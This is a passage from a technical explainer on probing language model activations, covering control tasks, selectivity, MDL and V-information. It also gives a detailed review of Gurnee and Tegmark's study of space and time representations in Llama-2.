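| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding the large hidden layer raises the probe's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 21 on the random ones. The larger probe's accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo had sorted words by part of speech. The linear probe's accuracy is better evidence, but that probe still memorised enough to get 71% of the random tags right. It has about 46,000 weights, one for each combination of 45 tags and 1,024 dimensions.

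Reducing the hidden layer to 10 neurons barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Penalising large weights or training on fewer sentences could also raise selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random inputs and neurons during training, did not consistently raise selectivity, although it was the most popular way of restraining probes.

The two probes also made different errors. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with a hidden layer often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, whereas the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden layer combined two features, "looks plural" and "is a proper noun", into a category that was not present in ELMo's representation of the word.

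The trade-off between accuracy and selectivity was sharper on a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0% accuracy with a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3%, but it scored even higher on the control task, at 93.0%. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe cannot find some information about sentence structure, and that a researcher who wants that information may need a more flexible probe.

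A high control score need not come from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that it does, after its own prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags. Hewitt and Liang's results also give reason to doubt it, because the same type of linear probe got about 76% of the random tags right on an untrained version of ELMo, 71% on ELMo's first layer and 65% on its second. None of these activations contain the random tags, but they all contain the identity of the word, which is easier to read from some than from others. This makes it harder to compare layers. The first layer gives slightly better accuracy on real tags than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but perhaps only because a probe can recognise words more easily there.

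A probe can also compute a property itself without being able to memorise much. Two hidden neurons are enough to multiply two inputs, and a probe that small is very bad at memorising a vocabulary. Selectivity therefore can't detect a simple calculation that the probe has learned, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

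The control must also match the shortcut the probe might use. Belinkov notes that random tags suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend the idea beyond that. In a list of place names, each name occurs once, so memorising a random latitude for it would not help on the test set. A more useful control would give all places in a country the same random latitude, so that a probe could succeed by recognising the country.

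*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls of this kind. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations from a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so position can't be the whole explanation. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

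### Networks with random weights

An alternative is to keep the real labels and replace the trained network with one that has random weights. If a probe does nearly as well on the random network, little of its score on the trained one is due to training. Alain and Bengio's untrained digit classifier already showed how well a probe can do on random weights.

Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's trained word vectors through layers that had never been trained. A linear probe on the output tagged 96.3% of words with the correct part of speech, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for the two trained layers. The random layers mix in information about neighbouring words but still leave each word easy to recognise, which is most of what tagging requires. Training made more difference on grammatical dependencies, where the bilinear probe reached 79.9% on the random layers and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer.

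This version of the baseline keeps the trained word vectors. Anything they contain counts towards the baseline, so the comparison measures only what training added in the layers above. Randomising the whole network would show what the text and the architecture provide without any learning.

The gap between trained and untrained networks also depends on how much data the probe is trained on. Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that the two kinds of network gave almost the same tagging accuracy when the probe was trained on many sentences, but that trained networks gave much higher accuracy when it was trained on far fewer.

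A network can also learn to encode a property that its task doesn't require. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained networks on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from these networks' activations. A probe's higher accuracy on a trained network than on a random one is therefore not enough to show that the trained network uses the property.

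### Counting the effort

Zhang and Bowman's result suggests measuring how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy, as well as the accuracy itself. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combined the two into a single number. In their setup, Alice has a set of activations with their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, or about 0.01 bits at $p = 0.99$. Without a probe, sending one of 45 equally likely tags takes about 5.5 bits.

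Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so the cost of giving him one has to count too. In the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. Both of them train the same probe on these labels, and she uses it to send the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue, with blocks that roughly double in size. If the first $t_1$ labels have $K$ possible values and $p_i$ is the probe after round $i$, the total length is

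$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_i \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1 \mid \text{their activations}).$$

If a probe needs only a few examples to learn the task, the remaining labels take few bits to encode. The second method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Weights that need little precision take few bits, and the fitting procedure removes neurons that take more bits to describe than they save in encoding the labels.

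Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's test with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. Layer 0 holds one vector per word, computed without context. The lengths are for the online code, in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
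| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags, because a word's random tag never depends on context and its real tag sometimes does. But the code for the random tags is 75% longer, since the probe has to learn them word by word. The variational code also needed a larger probe for the random tags. On layer 1, it kept 272 and 260 neurons in the probe's two hidden layers, compared with 55 and 35 for the real tags.

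The code lengths were also more stable than the accuracies. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 changed with the random seed, but their code lengths stayed clearly apart.

Code length also separated trained from random layers more clearly than accuracy did. In a second experiment, probes predicted the type of a phrase, such as noun phrase. Accuracy was 75.9% on the word vectors, 77.6% after random layers and 86.4% on ELMo's first trained layer. The online code lengths were 1,149, 1,081 and 570 kilobits, so the random layers shortened the code by only 6% and the trained layer shortened it by about half. The online and variational codes did not always rank the layers the same way. When the task was to decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter on random layers than on ELMo's second layer, but the online code was shorter on ELMo.

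Researchers still use the method, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). But it penalises a probe's own calculations only if they take many examples to learn. A flexible probe that learns multiplication from a few examples would still get a short code.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes altogether. They take the purpose of probing to be measuring the mutual information between the activation $X$ and the label $Y$:

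$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) \;\geq\; H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid X).$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, the average number of bits needed to send it without seeing the activation. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average number needed when the activation is used as well as possible, and $H_q(Y \mid X)$ is the number needed when the probe $q$ is used to read it. $H_q(Y \mid X)$ is never smaller than $H(Y \mid X)$, so a probe's estimate of the information the activation carries about the label, $H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid X)$, is either too low or exactly right. The best-performing probe gives the closest estimate, however complex it is. On this view it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the label or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can only learn the task from information in the representation.

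They also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a random-tag task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorizing words. They see no reason to penalize memorization, since memorizing words is a large part of knowing a language. On the mistagged names, they reply that the more flexible probe made fewer errors overall.

*Information-theoretic probing for linguistic structure* (2020) uses a control function as its baseline, which removes some of the activation's information. For example, it might keep only the identity of the word. The gain from context is then how much more information the full activation gives about the label. The paper tested BERT, a language model from Google, in eleven languages. BERT gave more information about parts of speech than static embeddings, which depend only on the word, in just five of them. It gave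 more information about grammatical dependencies in all eleven, but the gain was at most 12% of the label's entropy. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that control functions and control tasks are equivalent as long as both are randomised.

The estimated gain was negative in several languages. The true gain can't be negative, because processing can't add information, so even these strong probes missed some of the information BERT contained.

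Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove a result that raises a larger difficulty. Different sentences almost certainly give different BERT activations, so an ideal reader could recover the sentence from its activations. The activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would measure only a fact about the language, not about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that research should turn to how easily a reader can extract the information. They did not know how to define ease of extraction, but in a footnote they name the theory of Xu and colleagues as a possible exception.

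### Information for a given reader

The usable information of Xu and colleagues, from the first section, has a formula of the same form as mutual information. Let $\mathcal V$ be a family of predictors. Each predictor $f$ takes an activation $x$ and gives a probability distribution $f[x]$ over labels, or gives a distribution $f[\varnothing]$ without seeing an activation. The family must allow a predictor to ignore the activation. The uncertainty that remains for the best predictor in the family is

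$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right],$$

and the V-information is the amount by which seeing the activation reduces it:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

With no restriction on $\mathcal V$, this is the mutual information that Pimentel and colleagues want. The link to R² for linear predictors takes only a few steps to derive. For a number such as latitude, let each predictor give a normal distribution with a variance of ½, centred on a weighted sum $\phi(x)$ plus a constant. For this distribution, $-\log f[x](y)$ is the squared error $(y - \phi(x))^2$ plus a fixed amount (with $\phi$ now including the constant). Without the activation, the best prediction is the mean, and the expected squared error is the variance of $Y$. The fixed amounts cancel, which leaves

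$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \min_\phi \mathbb{E}\left[(y - \phi(x))^2\right] = R^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

This is the R² of the best possible linear predictor. With two labels, such as latitude and longitude, the sum of their variances replaces $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. Xu and colleagues state the result for "linear functions" without mentioning the constant, but the equation holds only with it unless the data are centred.

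The two sides of the dispute therefore use the same formula with different families of probes. In the product example, a flexible probe can fully recover the label both before and after the layer, so it can't detect that the layer did anything. A linear probe tests the narrower question of whether a linear function can recover the property from this layer. The answer depends on the network, and it matters because neurons begin by computing a weighted sum of their inputs.

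Belinkov notes that probing papers often used terms like the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of information without defining them. V-information defines such terms relative to a specified family of probes. It also makes comparing families useful. If a flexible probe does much better than a linear one on the same activations, the property is present but not fully available to linear probes. Gurnee and Tegmark made this comparison for places and dates, as the next section describes.

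Restricting the family of predictors also makes V-information easier to estimate from limited data. For linear predictors with bounded weights, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating V-information from $n$ items shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The guarantee holds only for new items from the same distribution as those $n$ items.

### New combinations of features

A linear probe can pass all these tests and still fail when features from its training data appear in a new combination. Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents "in Europe" as (1, 0), "after 1900" as (1, −1) and "battle" as (0, 1), and every event has exactly two of these features. The training set has no battles in Europe.

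| Event | In the training set | Activation | $h_1 - h_2$ | $2h_1 + h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Europe, after 1900 | yes | (2, −1) | 3 | 3 |
| Battle elsewhere, after 1900 | yes | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Battle in Europe, before 1900 | no | (1, 1) | 0 | 3 |

A penalised logistic regression trained on equal numbers of the two kinds of training event would use $h_1 - h_2$ and put the boundary at 2. It would correctly classify every training event and every test event of the same two kinds, but it would place the European battle outside Europe. A linear probe that uses $2h_1 + h_2$ with a boundary at 2.5 is right in all three cases, but the training set gives no reason to prefer it.

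Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with artificial data in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They generated lists of feature values between 0 and 1, with only a few above zero, and used a random matrix to compress each list into fewer dimensions. The probe had to predict whether the first feature was above 0.5. Whenever the first feature was active, the other active features all came from the first half of the list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. All the features appeared in the training data, but not in these test combinations.

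The alternative, sparse coding, uses the kind of compressed-sensing search described in the previous section, but first has to learn the features' representation vectors from the data. With 100 features, 10 of them active, and 47 dimensions, the linear probe got 68% of the new combinations right and sparse coding got 88%, given at least a thousand training examples. In a second experiment, with up to 500 features, the figures were 83% and 92%. With thousands of features, sparse coding could no longer learn the representation vectors and fell behind the linear probe. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues supplied the true vectors, sparse coding stayed at about 97%.

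They blame superposition. After the compression, a boundary that was flat in terms of the features may no longer be flat in terms of the activations, in which case no linear probe can match it. The example above shows another possible cause, in which a good linear probe exists but training on the available data doesn't find it. The gap between 68% and 88% is consistent with either cause.

No comparable evidence exists yet for language models. On eight text-classification tasks, linear probes and sparse coding scored almost the same, at 92.2% and 92.4% on the small model Pythia-70M and 95.6% and 95.8% on Google's Gemma-2-2B. But the test texts were the same kind as the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-language benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts from training. A random split can't replace one, because it normally puts examples of every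 common combination in both the training and test sets.

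## What did the space and time study do, and what did it find?

Gurnee and Tegmark released *Language Models Represent Space and Time* in October 2023 and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Researchers disagreed about whether a network trained only to predict the next token learns a huge collection of correlations or a coherent model of the world behind the text. Gurnee and Tegmark addressed this question by trying to extract a literal map from language models. They studied models from 2023, and others have since repeated parts of the study on newer ones.

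### Six sets of names

The study needed names with known positions in space or time, at several scales.

| Dataset | Items | Label | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | Los Angeles, Caspian Sea, St. Peter's Basilica |
| USA | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | Fenway Park, Riverside County |
| New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | Borden Avenue Bridge |
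| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | Cleopatra, Carl Sagan |
| Entertainment | 31,321 | Release date | Stephen King's It |
| Headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj |

The world places come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and include towns, natural features and structures such as railway stations. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only places whose English Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, as a rough sign that a language model would know them. The American set adds counties, postcodes and colleges. The New York places come from the city government's list of schools, churches, bridges and housing blocks, most of which are obscure.

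The historical figures died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, with at most 350 people per decade. The songs, films and books date from 1950 to 2020, and the headlines appeared in the *New York Times* between 2010 and 2020. Gurnee and Tegmark wanted headlines about datable events, so they took them only from the first ten pages of the print edition and from desks that cover current events, and left out any with a question mark.

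The paper lists some faults in its data. English Wikipedia over-represents English-speaking countries, and the United Kingdom has far more railway stations in the set than any other country, which might give a probe an unwanted clue. About a quarter of the world names also ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". A probe on the last token would have picked up the word "Iowa", so the researchers changed the name to "Iowa's Dallas County". The state is still in the text, though, and attention layers can still copy it forward to the last token.

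### Models and scoring

The study ran the names through the three sizes of Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (trained weights), and several models from Pythia, a family of smaller open models. It then probed every layer as described in the first section.

Besides R² and rank correlation, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* reports its own measure, proximity error. For each target, this is the fraction of entities whose predicted positions are closer to the target's true position than the target's own prediction is. The measure accounts for how many other places are nearby. An error of 500 km is serious for a city on the East Coast of the United States, where many other places lie within that distance, but much less serious in Siberia.

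Suppose a test set has 1,000 places and the probe puts Boston 500 km from its true location. If the predictions for 60 other places are closer to the real Boston than Boston's own prediction is, Boston's proximity error is 0.06. A Siberian town with the same 500 km error might have only three other predictions closer to it, for a proximity error of 0.003. With random predictions, half of the others would be closer on average, so chance is 0.5.

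### Accuracy by layer and model size

In all six datasets, R² rose smoothly through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that this agrees with research on how language models recall facts, which found that early and middle MLP layers retrieve information about a named subject, typically at the last token of its name.

The scores below are for activations taken 60% of the way through each model. For places, R² is the average over latitude and longitude. "MLP" is a non-linear probe with one hidden layer of 256 neurons.

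| Llama-2 | Probe | World | USA | New York | Historical figures | Entertainment | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Linear | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| 7B | MLP | 0.897 | 0.819 | 0.204 | 0.775 | 0.746 | 0.467 |
| 13B | Linear | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| 13B | MLP | 0.916 | 0.824 | 0.230 | 0.818 | 0.808 | 0.656 |
| 70B | Linear | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |
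| 70B | MLP | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.312 | 0.839 | 0.884 | 0.739 |

An R² of 0.911 leaves 8.9% of the variance unexplained. The typical error is the square root of that fraction, or about 30% of the labels' standard deviation. If the headlines' dates were spread evenly over ten years, their standard deviation would be 2.9 years, and the largest model's R² on headlines would mean a typical error of about a year and a half. In New York, the typical error is 80% of the standard deviation, which is only a little better than the 100% that would result from guessing the average position for every building.

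The linear probe's score rises with model size in every column. The gain is small for the world, where the smallest model already does well, and larger for headlines and New York. Gurnee and Tegmark describe the largest model's R² in New York as nearly twice that of the smaller ones, though in the table it is about 1.6 times that of the 7B model. They suggest that a large enough model could eventually form a detailed map of a city. A score of 0.359 is weak support for that suggestion, especially as Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, obtained 0.33 from the spelling of the New York names alone.

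The Pythia models did much worse than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the amount of training text explains the gap, since Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. They ran the remaining tests only on Llama-2.

### Do non-linear probes do better?

The MLP probe has over a million weights, while the linear probe has a few thousand per label. Yet the MLP probe scored at most 0.02 higher on any dataset and often scored lower. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least that both are linearly decodable.

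This evidence is weaker for headlines than for the world dataset. On headlines, the MLP scores 0.467 and the linear probe scores 0.564. A network with 256 hidden neurons can imitate a linear function, so the MLP has overfitted or stopped at a poor solution. Its lower score reflects how hard it was to train on this data, and is weak evidence about whether the layer holds more information in non-linear form. On the world dataset, the MLP does slightly better than the linear probe for all three models, and for the largest it cuts the unexplained variance from 8.9% to 7.4%. A linear probe therefore misses some positional information in these layers, but most of what the MLP found was also linearly available. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later fitted curves and surfaces to the same places and release dates in Llama-2-7B.

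### The effect of the words before a name

A name's activation also depends on the text before it, so Gurnee and Tegmark repeated the probing with several prompts in front of the names. One was a direct question about the fact, as in "What is the latitude and longitude of". In others, they specified that the place was in the United States or in New York, which should help with ambiguous names such as "City Hall". Neither kind of prompt changed R² much.

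The researchers expected a question about location to add little. When a model of this type processes a name, it hasn't yet seen the text that follows, so training favors retrieving information that would suit any continuation. That information would already include the location.

Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by an amount that surprised Gurnee and Tegmark. Writing the whole name in capitals lowered them less. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the effect of capitals to the tokenizer, which usually splits a name in capitals into different and less familiar fragments that early layers have to reassemble. For headlines, they also tried adding a full stop and probing its activation instead of the last word's. This clearly improved the score, which suggests that the model stores a summary of the sentence at the full stop.

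The coordinates therefore depend partly on context. A probe's score measures what is linearly available when a name appears alone or after a short question, and the same place's coordinates could be harder to read when its name appears in the middle of unrelated text.

### A probe that draws the map itself

Gurnee and Tegmark raise an objection to their own result. A language model very probably has features such as "is in Norway" and "is in France". A linear probe could multiply each one by the average latitude of its country and add up the results. It would then predict latitudes well even if the model stored no latitudes.

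Suppose a layer has three features, "in Norway", "in France" and "in Egypt", each 1 or 0, with representation vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The training towns have average latitudes of 65, 46 and 27 degrees. The probe learns

$$\hat y = 65\, z_{\text{Norway}} + 46\, z_{\text{France}} + 27\, z_{\text{Egypt}},$$

which is a weighted sum of the activations, because each feature is one. On six test towns it gives:

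| Town | True latitude | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tromsø | 70 | 65 |
| Oslo | 60 | 65 |
| Paris | 49 | 46 |
| Marseille | 43 | 46 |
| Cairo | 30 | 27 |
| Aswan | 24 | 27 |

The squared errors add up to 86, and the squared distances from the mean latitude of 46 add up to 1,530. R² is therefore 0.94, which is higher than any score in the study.

Yet the layer contains no geography beyond the list of countries. The three vectors are all equally far apart, so nothing in the activations places France between Norway and Egypt. The numbers 65, 46 and 27 come from the labels. If the labels had swapped Norway and Egypt, the probe would have learned the swapped map just as easily and scored equally well on test towns with swapped labels.

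An ordinary test set can't detect this, because its towns come from the same countries as those in the training set. A linear probe on the world data has thousands of weights for each coordinate, which is more than enough to learn the roughly 200 countries.

### Holding out whole countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark used a block holdout, in which they removed a whole country from the training set, fit the probe to the rest, and tested it on that country. They did the same with American states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years.

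If the layer held only country features, the probe could not place a country left out of its training data. If Norway were left out in the example, no training town would have the feature "in Norway", so the probe would give that feature no weight. It would then predict a latitude of 36.5 degrees, the average of France and Egypt, for every Norwegian town.

Now suppose the layer also holds a north–south coordinate, along a further perpendicular direction, with a value of 2 for Norway, 0 for France and −2 for Egypt. A probe trained on France and Egypt could use this coordinate alone, at 9.5 degrees per unit, and would then put Norway at exactly 65. But a ridge penalty favours small weights, and the cheapest way to produce the 19-degree difference between France and Egypt is to spread it over everything that distinguishes them. With a very small penalty the fit comes out at about

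$$\hat y = 42.8 + 6.3\,u + 3.2\, z_{\text{France}} - 3.2\, z_{\text{Egypt}},$$

where $u$ is the coordinate. This gives 46 for France and 27 for Egypt, as it should. For Norway it gives 55.5.

| What the layer holds | Prediction for Norway when held out |
|---|---|
| Country features only | 36.5 |
| Country features and a north–south coordinate | 55.5 |
| (True average) | 65 |

In the second case, the probe correctly places Norway north of France, but not far enough north. It used country membership to account for a third of the difference in latitude between France and Egypt, and it has no corresponding correction for Norway.

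Gurnee and Tegmark saw a similar pattern when they plotted the probe's predictions for held-out countries and states. The probe usually placed a held-out country in the right direction from the centre of the training data, but at the wrong distance. They conclude that the model has its own coordinates, which also cover held-out countries, and that the probe memorises the conversion from those coordinates to latitude and longitude. The probe therefore preserves relative positions, which are in the activations, but can get absolute positions wrong because it fitted the conversion to other countries.

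The table gives the average proximity error for items from each kind of block, first when the block contributed to the training set and then when it did not.

| Dataset | Block | 7B, included | 7B, held out | 70B, included | 70B, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| USA | State | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York | Borough | 0.331 | 0.473 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
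| Historical figures | Century | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Entertainment | Decade | 0.147 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Leaving a country out of the probes' training data more than doubles the error, while leaving out a century barely changes it. In New York, the probes do little better than chance on a borough left out of training.

Chance is also a lenient standard here. Like the probe in the example, one that used only country features would place all of a held-out country's towns near the middle of the training data rather than scatter them at random. If the other items have accurate predictions, always predicting the middle gives an average proximity error of 0.375 for evenly spread dates and about 0.29 for places spread evenly over a disc. The error of 0.164 for held-out countries is well below 0.29, so country features alone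 are unlikely to explain the world result.

Model size makes less difference when the probe is tested on a state missing from its training set. For American places, the error fell from 0.144 in the smallest model to 0.121 in the largest when the training set included places from the same state, but only from 0.192 to 0.188 when it did not. The largest model's advantage in the United States therefore seems to come mostly from information that a probe can use only after seeing labelled places from the same state. This could be more precise information about which state each place is in, or finer detail within each state.

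### Why the evidence is weak

Gurnee and Tegmark call the block holdouts weak evidence that the probes extract features the model has learned. Besides features for countries, the model could have features for groups that cross the boundaries of the blocks, such as "Nordic", "Mediterranean" or "in Africa".

For example, if Sweden and Finland are in the training set, a probe can learn a latitude of about 63 for "Nordic" and apply it to Norway. Using only yes-or-no features, the probe would place Norway far to the north, roughly where it belongs, but not exactly, because the finer features would be missing. A hierarchy of overlapping groups would therefore produce the same pattern as a coordinate, with the right direction and an inexact distance.

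The same applies to the results for time, even though they look much stronger. The largest model's proximity error for historical figures is 0.115 without any holdout. No century can contribute more than 3,500 of the 37,539 people, or 9%, so the probe's ordinary error spans more people than any century contains. Features as broad as "medieval" or "ancient Roman" might be enough for that accuracy, and holding out one century would leave them almost intact. The small increase in error under the holdout still rules out a probe that relies on a separate feature for each century, because its predictions for a missing century would fall near the middle of the timeline.

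How much this matters depends on the claim being made. A model that represents a place as Nordic, coastal and European has some information about where it is, and a fine enough hierarchy of such groups would be hard to distinguish from a map. But the arrangement of the groups would still come from the probe, because yes-or-no features with perpendicular directions leave every group equally far from every other.

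### Holding out whole types of entity

The model could also represent the latitude of a city and the latitude of a lake along different directions. A probe trained on both types would add the two readings together and look like a single latitude direction. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by training probes without one entire type of entity, such as books in the entertainment data. They left out only types that made up less than half of a dataset.

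In the largest model, the average error for the missing types rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places, from 0.173 to 0.203 for American places and from 0.266 to 0.322 for New York places. It stayed at 0.149 for historical figures, but rose from 0.144 to 0.219 for headlines and from 0.159 to 0.271 for entertainment, the largest increase.

For entertainment, the rank correlation still remained high. The probe sorted the type left out of training from old to new, but its dates were all off by the same amount. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this to the types being unevenly distributed over the decades. A probe trained without books uses a constant fitted to songs and films, so if books are older on average, its dates for them all come out too late.

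This test supports its conclusion better than the block holdouts do. If cities and lakes had separate, perpendicular directions for latitude, a probe trained without lakes could not usefully predict their latitude. The small increases for places suggest that most of the positional information is shared across types. That information could still be group membership, since "in Norway" applies to lakes as well as cities.

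### Probes with only a few weights

A third check limited how much a probe could memorise. Gurnee and Tegmark computed the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and fitted the probe to only the first $k$. This left the probes with between a hundredth and a thousandth as many weights as before.

The rank correlation rose much faster than R² as the number of components, $k$, increased. The first few components mostly separated types of entity, such as cities from buildings, but the first dozen or so also showed the order of places and dates. Gurnee and Tegmark interpreted the gap between the two measures as they had the block holdout results. They took it to mean that the positions are prominent in the activations, and that the probe needs its many other weights to convert them into degrees or years.

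The test is also relevant to the objection about countries. With a dozen weights, a probe can't learn an arbitrary latitude for each of 200 countries. If it still puts most of them in the right order, the activations must already place neighbouring countries near each other, at least by region. They could do this with a continuous coordinate or with about a dozen broad regional features, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

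### What the study claims about world models

The abstract of the first version concluded that the results support the view that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, written soon after the release, had little doubt about the results but rejected this conclusion. In his view, something in a network can correlate with space or time without being a causal or semantic model of either.

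The ICLR version is more careful. Its abstract contrasts superficial statistics with "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world", and Gurnee and Tegmark now claim only that the models have the basic ingredients of a world model. They state that representations of space and time are not by themselves a dynamic causal world model. Besides giving the positions of things, as a map does, a dynamic model would have to predict what happens when something changes.

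The researchers had other reservations from the start. A model may not use everything a probe can decode, so they looked for evidence of use in individual neurons with weights similar to the probe's, and found some that respond to place or date. The datasets also contain many entities that the models have probably never learned about, which lowers the scores by an unknown amount. And in preliminary experiments, the models had trouble answering simple questions about relations in space and time unless they reasoned in several steps. A linear probe can thus read approximate coordinates for two places from a model that has trouble answering directly how the places are related.

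In *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, the linguist and machine-learning researcher Sebastian Ruder questioned the novelty of the findings more than their interpretation. Much older models had already produced map-like representations of places, so he found the result unsurprising and thought the study needed those models as baselines. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) later provided such a baseline by scoring static embeddings on the same data.

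### The conjecture of a mesh

Gurnee and Tegmark doubt that the models themselves use latitude and longitude as coordinates. They conjecture that the models' basic representation is a hierarchical mesh of reference points at several scales, with each place represented as a weighted combination of the nearest points at each scale.

Lyon, for example, lies roughly halfway between Paris and Marseille. At the scale of France, a mesh might represent it as half of the Paris point and half of the Marseille point. At a coarser scale, it would be mostly "western Europe" with a little "Mediterranean". A linear probe that had learned latitudes of 49 for Paris and 43 for Marseille would read Lyon as

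$$0.5 \times 49 + 0.5 \times 43 = 46,$$

which is correct to within half a degree.

The probe would compute the same sum as in the objection about countries, with reference points in place of countries. But unlike a country, a reference point can apply to a place to a greater or lesser degree. Lyon's activation lies between those of Paris and Marseille, and nearby places share most of their reference points, so the activations already reflect which places are neighbours. The probe only has to supply the latitude of each reference point.

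A mesh would also fit the results of the block holdouts. Leaving out France would remove the training examples for its local points, but the coarser points would still have examples from neighbouring countries. The probe would then put French towns in the right part of the world, but not in their precise locations.

Gurnee and Tegmark expect larger models to have more reference points, finer scales (down to neighbourhoods within a city) and more accurate weights. They did not test the conjecture, but proposed using sparse autoencoders, networks that try to split activations into individual features, to look for the reference points directly. They also suggested probing a model at successive stages of its training to see whether separate "is in this place" features combine into a map suddenly or gradually.

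### Replications on other models

Later researchers have reproduced the basic result in every model family they tried. In the most recent and closest replication, Garg repeated the New York probe on Llama-2-7B in 2026 and got an R² of 0.218, compared with the published 0.219.

*More than Correlation* (2023) found similar results in DeBERTa-v2, a model that reads text in both directions at once. A linear probe's error in locating cities fell with depth and leveled off around the 12th of the model's 24 layers, about halfway through, as in Llama-2.

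*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) used almost the same world dataset as the space and time study on a wide range of models, from very small versions of BERT to Llama-2. R² also increased steadily with size within most of these model families, and even tiny models gave recognisable maps. Size was not the only factor, since BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, did as well as the Pythia model with a billion.

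Larger models have wider activations, which give a probe more weights to fit. To check whether this explained the trend, Godey and colleagues joined each activation to a copy of itself, doubling its length. The scores fell slightly, and they concluded that width alone was not the cause. The check doesn't support that conclusion well, because a weighted sum of a vector and its copy is still a weighted sum of the vector, so the doubled activations gave the probe nothing new to fit. Reducing the larger model's activations to the width of the smaller one's would be a more direct test.

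The study also found that accuracy varied by region, which a single R² for the whole world does not show. Errors were largest in Oceania, South Asia and South America. As models grew, the average error fell on every continent, but errors became more unequal across countries. In the Pythia models, accuracy was somewhat higher for places in countries whose names appeared more often in a sample of the training text, and was unrelated to a place's own population.

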